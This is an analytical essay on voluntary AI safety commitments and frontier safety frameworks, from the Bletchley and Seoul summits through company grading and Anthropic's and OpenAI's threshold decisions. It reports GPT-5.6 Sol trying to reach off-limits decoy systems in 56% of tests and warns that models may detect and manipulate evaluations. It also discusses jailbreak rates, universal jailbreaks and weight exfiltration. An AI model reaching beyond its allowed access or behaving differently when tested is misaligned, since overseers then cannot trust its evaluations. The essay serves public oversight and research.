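Nate Soares and Matthew Gray produced a second ranking in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Like the Cambridge group, both put Anthropic at or near the top, Amazon fifth and Meta last, but they placed OpenAI clearly above Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Soares thought all six policies deserved an F, and he argued for an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He judged whether each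 policy was adequate, whereas the Cambridge group checked only whether it matched the government's list.

Gray doubted that written answers gave reviewers much to evaluate. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another $20,000, and he wondered whether the difference mattered. He recommended also looking at companies' track records. Soares wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company's work was, so that governments would not have to rely on the company's own claims. He also warned that if the leading developers stop because their tests show danger, smaller groups may be only a little way behind, which no single company's policy can solve.

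### What 76 experts expected to work

A company could follow every practice in the guide without knowing which ones reduced risk. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) sought expert opinion on this question in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They collected measures from the literature, including the British guide, and used a workshop to help refine the list to 27. They then invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to take a survey, and 76 completed it.

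Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. They also picked the ten measures that they thought would work best together. Three measures did best overall:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70 to 91% of respondents considered effective, depending on the risk;
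- assessing risks before release, with 70 to 86%;
- audits by third parties before release, with 62 to 87%.

All three appear in some form in the British guide. Almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits in their top ten. They thought less of measures that depend only on a company's internal processes, such as spending more on safety. Between 51 and 78% agreed with intolerable-risk thresholds, but the survey's thresholds are set by a third party, while under the guide developers set their own. Opinions on advanced information security were mixed, perhaps because respondents rated it against all four risks and protecting a model's weights does little to prevent discrimination.

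The percentages show how many experts expected a measure to help, not how much it would help, so 87% agreement on audits is compatible with a small reduction in risk. Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine favourable conditions, in which the law requires each measure, the company carries it out well and a capable regulator supervises it. None of those conditions held for the British guide in October 2023. Several respondents pointed out that effectiveness depended heavily on such conditions. The sample may also be skewed, since only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. People in companies might have known more about which measures fail in practice, though they also have reasons to prefer less demanding ones.

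Uuk and colleagues called for direct evidence, such as changes in the rate of incidents and what the measures cost. Two later reviews are more thorough than the 2023 scoring but do not supply this evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted so that a minor practice does not count as much as a major one. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They relied largely on public documents, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey that four of the companies did not answer. Neither review tests whether, for example, an outside audit leads to fewer dangerous releases than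 an internal one.

### Flexibility and triggers

With so little evidence, the government had good reason to keep the list flexible in 2023. Evaluation methods were immature, and a threshold written into the guide might have been arbitrary or soon out of date. It was also unclear what to measure. OpenAI, in a passage that MIRI quotes, warned that capabilities could increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. A trigger based on a model's size would miss such a jump. Companies also release models in different ways, and a filter on the developer's servers doesn't work for a model that people run on their own computers. The government also got seven companies to publish their policies within weeks, without a law requiring it.

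The objection is that a company can adopt the easy practices, postpone the hard ones and still claim to be following the guide. Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, argued during the summit week that proposals for capability scaling could not be relied on for an honest assessment of risk (Stilgoe, in *Figuring on Biggering*). Even the most developed policy, Anthropic's, had this weakness. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of that policy with the British guidance by the think tank IAPS, recommended above all that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

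The objection is convincing about triggers but weaker as an argument for uniform numbers. The government could have let companies set their own thresholds and still asked each to publish them by a certain date, name the person who decides, and explain which practices it had rejected. Outsiders could then have held a company to what it published, even if its thresholds were too lax. The guide contains most of these ideas, but only as options. On the day it appeared, five of the six companies that the Cambridge group reviewed had no published scaling policy. The following year in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds before the Paris summit.

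## The Seoul commitments of 2024: companies promise thresholds and safeguards

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further than the British guide's list of options. Each company promised to decide how much risk was too much, hold back any model whose risk it could not keep below that level, and publish its plan before the Paris summit in February 2025.

There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given Britain's AI safety institute that access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

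### Who signed

The first sixteen signatories came from four regions:

- North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Cohere from Canada;
- Europe: Mistral AI from France;
- the Middle East: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates;
- Asia: Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China.

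Four more companies joined later: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The UK government last extended its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20 signatories. Two important Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Rishi Sunak stressed that the companies came from many parts of the world. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

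### The eight paragraphs

The commitments have three headings: managing risk (paragraphs I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). AGORA holds a copy of the text, which comes down to this:

| Paragraph | What the companies promise | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks over a model's whole life, including before release | They assess before and during training, and consider outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
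| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them with examples, and monitor how close each model comes | Home governments contribute "as appropriate" |
| III | Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | No minimum safeguard |
| IV | Set out what they will do at a threshold, and stop if they cannot keep the risk below it | The company itself judges the remaining risk |
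| V | Keep investing in better assessments, thresholds and safeguards | No amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | No particular post, and no definition of "sufficient" |
| VII | Publish how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, and give trusted bodies more detail | Exceptions for information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's compliance | "How, if at all" |

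The signatories also affirmed a list of good practices, such as attacking their own models before release and labelling AI-generated content. Most of these practices appear in the British guide.

Paragraph II lets a company define its thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how it releases the model.

Paragraph IV contains the most demanding promise. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue to develop or release it only if the company judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the same company sets the threshold, tests the model and judges the remaining risk. If a model gives good advice on growing pathogens, for example, a company that trusts its filter can decide that the remaining risk is low enough and release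 the model. The text gives outsiders no right to see or dispute the calculation.

It is also unclear how firmly paragraph IV binds the signatories. They may change the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" if they publicly explain why. Taken literally, that includes paragraph IV, so a company could drop its promise to stop and still comply by explaining why. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but must still keep them there. The text supports either reading, and the signatories set up no body to decide between them.

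### Which of the five questions the text answers

The Seoul text specifies who must act much better than the Bletchley Declaration does, because it names the companies. Each company decides which of its staff is responsible.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and anyone could check whether they had. They also promised to hold back dangerous models, but each company sets its own threshold for danger, so two signatories could treat the same model differently without either breaking its promise.

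In outline, a company must test, compare the result with its threshold, add safeguards, and stop if the safeguards are not enough. The text gives no score, security standard or minimum testing time for any of these steps.

The Seoul text does not require anyone to check a company's work, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores its own threshold. But publication lets outsiders compare companies. Ben Garfinkel, whose proposals for Bletchley had included similar company promises, expected the text to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety".

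Much of the technical work remained to be done in November 2024, less than three months before the companies were due to publish their frameworks. That month, Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited about 100 people to a conference near San Francisco on how to write them. The organisers asked for papers on how evaluations might miss risks, how well safeguards work, and the question "Who should set thresholds and why?"

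### The governments' own promise

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government described this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers promised only to work on proposals, not to adopt any.

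The ministers described possible severe risks more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration had. One example was a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, though an evaluator would still need to know how much help counts as meaningful. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

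The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India were among the countries that backed the statement. China joined the discussions but did not back it, although a Chinese company, Zhipu, had accepted the companies' commitments. The ministers did not put an institution in charge of drafting the proposals or agree on a procedure for choosing between them.

### Why AI is harder than nuclear power

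During the Paris summit, the British institute and the OECD brought AI companies and researchers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* gives two main reasons why the numerical limits of older industries are hard to copy. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so nobody can list all the ways they might cause harm.

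A little arithmetic shows how much the lack of data matters. Suppose that a regulator wants the probability of a serious accident to be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and that the only evidence is a record of years without one. If the true probability were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no accident in 1,000 years of operation would be

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90,

so a clean record of that length would prove very little. It would take about 30,000 accident-free years to bring the chance down to 5%.

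Nuclear engineers don't wait that long, because they have plenty of data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and can combine these rates into a probability for the whole plant. Doing the same for the path from a model to a biological attack is much harder, because nobody has good failure rates for steps such as getting past the filters or succeeding in a laboratory. Developers also replace their best models within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades with much the same design.

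Some participants in Paris objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a good reason for governments to set provisional limits early, but it doesn't give them a way to measure whether a company is within those limits. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but someone still has to translate an acceptable level of risk into a level of capability, and the participants had no agreed method for this.

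They also warned against applying one standard of evidence to every danger, since cybercrime is well established and loss of control is a newer concern. Choosing a limit means deciding how safe is safe enough. Participants recognised that this is a value judgement, and that a precise-looking probability can hide it.

### What happened in Paris and New Delhi

Governments delivered the full edition of the international scientific report, which they had looked forward to in Seoul, but they did not deliver shared thresholds. Under the Seoul plan, proposals for these should have been ready by the Paris session. The OECD had run an expert survey and a public consultation on the subject, but its account of the session describes the discussions there as having "started this urgent process".

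The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers at the Paris summit emphasised the benefits of AI over its harms, which raised doubts about the future of the Seoul goals. France, China and India signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain, one of the two governments that had collected the companies' promises in Seoul, said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The government of the United States, where most of those companies are based, was turning against regulation, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

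India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain both endorsed its declaration, which was voluntary and set no risk thresholds. The declaration dealt mostly with access to AI and its economic and social benefits. Companies made new promises at the summit about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

Without shared thresholds, each company set its own. The excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, show how much the thresholds for biological weapons differ. G42 watches for a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon. Microsoft's "high" level includes meaningful help for a person with some scientific education in developing and delivering a known agent.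 Magic describes a model with which a non-expert could make "a viable pandemic agent". A model might well reach G42's threshold long before it reached Magic's.

### How many companies published

METR also tracks which companies have kept their promise to publish. An early version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, apparently from around the time of the Paris deadline, lists frameworks from eleven of the 20 signatories, including ten of the original sixteen. xAI's was still a draft. Of the other nine signatories, seven had produced nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

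METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, the newest of them NVIDIA's, and still counted twelve in December. It listed six companies that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight, apparently including IBM and Samsung, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still reported no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

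A company could also publish a framework without doing everything it had promised. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group's announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, lists Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something.

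METR's comparison allows a rough check of the central promises. Of the twelve frameworks in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all three. A framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise, since paragraph II allows other kinds of threshold. The four frameworks with no conditions for halting development are harder to excuse.

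The ministers' second example of severe risk, evading human oversight, was also missing from several frameworks. METR's list of the dangers each framework covers has no entry on loss of control or autonomous AI for Meta, G42, Cohere or NVIDIA. Cohere explicitly rejected such risks because it considered the research on their likelihood immature. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute.

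### How graders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study with 65 criteria, came from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. Its researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention a practice, 25% for a partial treatment with few details and 75% for a thorough one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers proposed the scores and two others reviewed them.

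The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and uses letter grades. Frameworks are one of its six areas, alongside subjects such as current harms and whistleblowing. The last column of the table below gives its grade for frameworks only, and a dash means the index did not cover the company.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 |
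|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes | 24% | – |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | 18% | – |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | 18% | – |
| xAI | yes | yes | no | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | no | no | yes | 16% | – |
| Magic | yes | no | yes | 11% | – |
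| Naver | no | yes | no | 10% | – |
| Cohere | no | no | no | 8% | – |

SaferAI's scores are very low partly because its benchmark was deliberately ambitious and came from industries with decades of experience, so it is fairer to compare companies with what the AI industry has already shown to be possible. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can assign responsibility for risk, as paragraph VI calls for, without waiting for any scientific advance. Yet the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

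The researchers also found that companies were weak on the more technical paragraphs. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" were not tied to measurable conditions. Most companies used discretionary language about major steps such as pausing development. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors.

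These scores measure companies' written frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one with a thin framework. SaferAI gave credit for having a threshold even if the company had set it too high to catch a dangerous model. The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded companies on more than their promises, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Reviewers graded each company in the areas they knew best and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall results ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Among the eight companies with an earlier grade, four grades had fallen since winter 2025, one had risen and three were unchanged. Small changes may not mean much, because the institute had added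 two indicators and a new reviewer.

Z.ai, a Chinese company, got a D− for frameworks without having published one, only slightly below xAI's D. The reviewers attributed Z.ai's grade largely to the regulation it works under. The institute could not verify companies' claims or judge how much they spent on protecting model weights. Under one indicator, it gave companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice.

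The two sets of grades confirm each other less than they seem to, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade the frameworks, although its own reviewers did the scoring. The two organisations still disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models.

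### Did the promise change what companies do?

The sceptical view is that the leading developers merely signed up to what they were already doing. METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September, eight months before Seoul. In the British press release, OpenAI's representative said the company had adopted its framework the year before. The governments allowed for this by asking for new frameworks only from companies that did not yet have one.

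This explains the leading companies' behavior but not the others'. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and its tracker listed eleven around the Paris deadline. Some of those companies might have published anyway, since the European Union was preparing rules that would require similar documents. But the deadline appears to have had an effect, because companies published many new frameworks in those six months, one more in March, and none in the rest of 2025. The drop also suggests that the pressure on the remaining companies disappeared after the deadline.

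There is much less evidence that the promise changed which models companies released, or with what safeguards. xAI is a discouraging case. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability, according to SaferAI's study. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had also released the model without the evaluation report it had promised. Outsiders could spot this because the draft was public, but they had no way to act on it under the Seoul text.

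Other signatories have also retreated. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, although they had promised in Seoul to publish their reasons for any changes. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. In some cases, it reported, they had made a pause depend on what competitors do, a condition that is not in Paragraph IV.

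On this evidence, the Seoul commitments probably led several companies to publish plans that they would otherwise have released later or not at all, but did not make them follow those plans. The plans now matter more because legislators have started to use them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A law like this penalizes companies for breaking their own promises, which gives them a reason to keep those promises vague unless the law specifies what they must contain.

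## Inside two developers: how Anthropic and OpenAI act on their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest in SaferAI's grading, have both had to decide what to do about a model that might have crossed one of their thresholds. Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025 over Claude Opus 4 and the risk of biological weapons, and OpenAI faced it in the summer of 2026 over GPT-6 Astra and the risk of cyberattacks.

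### Anthropic's threshold for weapons

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Until 2026 it consisted mainly of conditional rules that required the company to have a stricter set of safeguards in place if a model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic calls each set an AI Safety Level. Level 2 covered all its models until May 2025. Under it, the company trains models to refuse dangerous requests and protects the weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards should also withstand skilled attackers who don't work for a state, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

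The relevant threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background, such as an undergraduate degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon. Testing this directly would mean helping someone build a weapon, so Anthropic used indirect tests. It gave models tasks related to acquiring a virus, had experts try to get dangerous help from them, and examined how well they used tools.

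Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous top model, had stayed well below the threshold but had improved on some of these tests. Opus 4 did clearly better. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still evaluating the model when it was released. Anthropic applied the stricter Level 3 safeguards anyway, because its policy required them for any model it could not yet show to be far enough below the threshold. It kept the option of removing them if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

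This rule about doubtful cases may be the most useful part of the policy. Under it, Anthropic applies the safeguards first and finishes its tests later. Evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, so waiting for proof that a model is dangerous would delay the safeguards. Anthropic could act on the rule in May 2025 because it had been building the Level 3 safeguards since at least October 2024. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply them to its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were needed.

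However, such a rule is harder for outsiders to check. The first version of the policy relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic's best tests changed often, and fixed ones might miss new dangers, so since October 2024 the company has instead had to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. Evaluators can agree on a test score more easily than on whether an argument is convincing.

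### The misuse filters

Developers rely more on safeguards they add around the finished model than on keeping dangerous knowledge out of it, because keeping it out is rarely enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the biology that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps people develop vaccines, and a model may work out dangerous things by combining harmless facts.

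Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time, often fails and would require repeated help. Anthropic therefore designed its filters without needing them to block every isolated fact, such as a chemical formula that anyone can look up. Their main target is what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards. The most worrying ones, according to Anthropic's companion report on the safeguards, would get accurate, detailed answers to "the majority of questions within a domain".

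To build the filters, staff wrote a set of rules, which they call a constitution. It sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, possibly legitimate but related to weapons, and clearly harmless. Staff then generated artificial examples of each group and trained separate language models to tell them apart. These models, called Constitutional Classifiers, read users' messages and Claude's answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered all four kinds of weapon.

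Several slower measures back up the filters. More powerful classifiers search past conversations for attacks that the filters missed. Outside researchers earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks. In a trial round before the launch, they and other testers found a few that might have worked, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. Contractors watch online forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. When one turns up, staff generate many similar examples and train the filters on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Anthropic can also exempt vetted organisations from some of the filters, for instance when their research requires it, and monitors how they use the exemption.

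The launch report leaves detailed results to separate technical papers. It says the filters "substantially" reduce successful jailbreaks, require a "moderate" amount of extra computing, and raise false alarms on only a narrow range of traffic. These terms are too vague to hold a company to. The policy is no more exact about what counts as success. Tests must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help, but a footnote leaves open how many hours testers should spend, how much access they should have, and what result counts as a pass.

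Anthropic's reason is that the right standard depends on how quickly it can find and repair a weakness. A filter that sometimes fails may be good enough if the company notices within hours, while a better filter may be inadequate if a jailbreak circulates for months. But a company could set a target based on this reasoning, such as a maximum time that a known universal jailbreak may remain usable. Staff could work towards that limit, and an auditor could use the company's logs to check whether it was met.

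### Protecting the weights

For Level 3, Anthropic also introduced more than 100 new security controls. One requires anyone who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expires automatically, and a thief who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval.

A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model's weights form a very large file, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft. Suppose the file takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second, copying it would take

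8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. At one megabit per second it would take about three months. The limit therefore protects the weights only if the monitoring is faster than the thief. Anthropic called its 2025 limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

The policy also expected that 5 to 10% of employees would need to work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. This only just meets the standard, but the staffing level is one of the few parts of the framework that an auditor could check by counting.

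Anthropic also specifies how capable an attacker it should be able to keep out, which the British guide of 2023 left open. Level 3 covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources.

Anthropic narrowed this list on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the only insiders the standard excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded help through a universal jailbreak than through theft. However, a single employee who published the weights could give many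 people unguarded access. The two-person rule still makes this harder. Even if Anthropic was right about the threat, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a standard or making it easier just before having to meet it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because the model might break into other computers from inside the laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

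OpenAI had rated earlier models High in cybersecurity (Tarre, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, 2026). On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model it had put at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

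OpenAI acted before the confirmation, which took 25 days. In mid-August it described work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra's results and the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

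OpenAI then gave Astra difficult tasks to see whether it would try to reach systems that were off limits. Astra kept to its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests. Astra's result is encouraging, but a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model that recognises a decoy has a reason to leave it alone. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

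The Critical level requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI did not learn that Astra might be Critical until it had a version capable enough to test. By then, some of the development that the safeguards should have protected had already taken place. A developer can reduce this problem by testing early in training and by setting a lower trigger for the protections that take longest to build.

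OpenAI decided to release Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and later to more users through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Other customers would get a version with stricter safeguards. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt long tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when an action is flagged, ChatGPT users may have to review it, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

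The National CIO Review also reports that, in attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that succeeded fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra. This would still not stop a persistent attacker, because the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 59% (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore has good reason to restrict who can use the strongest functions as well as what the model will answer. Readers would also need to know how often the safeguards block harmless work to judge their drawbacks.

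A model with Astra's abilities would not cross any cyberattack threshold at Anthropic, because the company's policy has none. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as a subject under assessment, but the 2026 rewrite removed that listing. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI put the same danger at its highest level, and the Seoul commitments allow both choices.

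### How Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic changed its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the full log of changes.

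| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Arguments replace tests specified in advance; up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes; two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the Level 3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no general pledge to pause |
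| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for AI research revised again; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the unredacted risk reports |

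Some of these changes followed failures to meet the earlier text. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It disclosed both lapses and judged that they had created very little risk. It then doubled the maximum interval between assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, and few companies publish their own lapses, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed.

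The February 2026 rewrite, Version 3.0, went much further and dropped Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Under that commitment, made in the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

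Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models appear before such studies end. Second, governments had become less interested in safety rules. Third, no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that its strictest security level, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

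These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how far the protection Anthropic considers adequate can differ from the protection it is prepared to guarantee. The rewrite dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and split the rest into two groups. For known types of weapon, the test is still whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, and Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as Level 3. For novel weapons capable of causing a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19, the test is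 whether a model could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. At this level, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights roughly to the second-highest of RAND's security levels, which is meant to keep out state attackers. In the same table, it promises to apply protections of Level 3 strength to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

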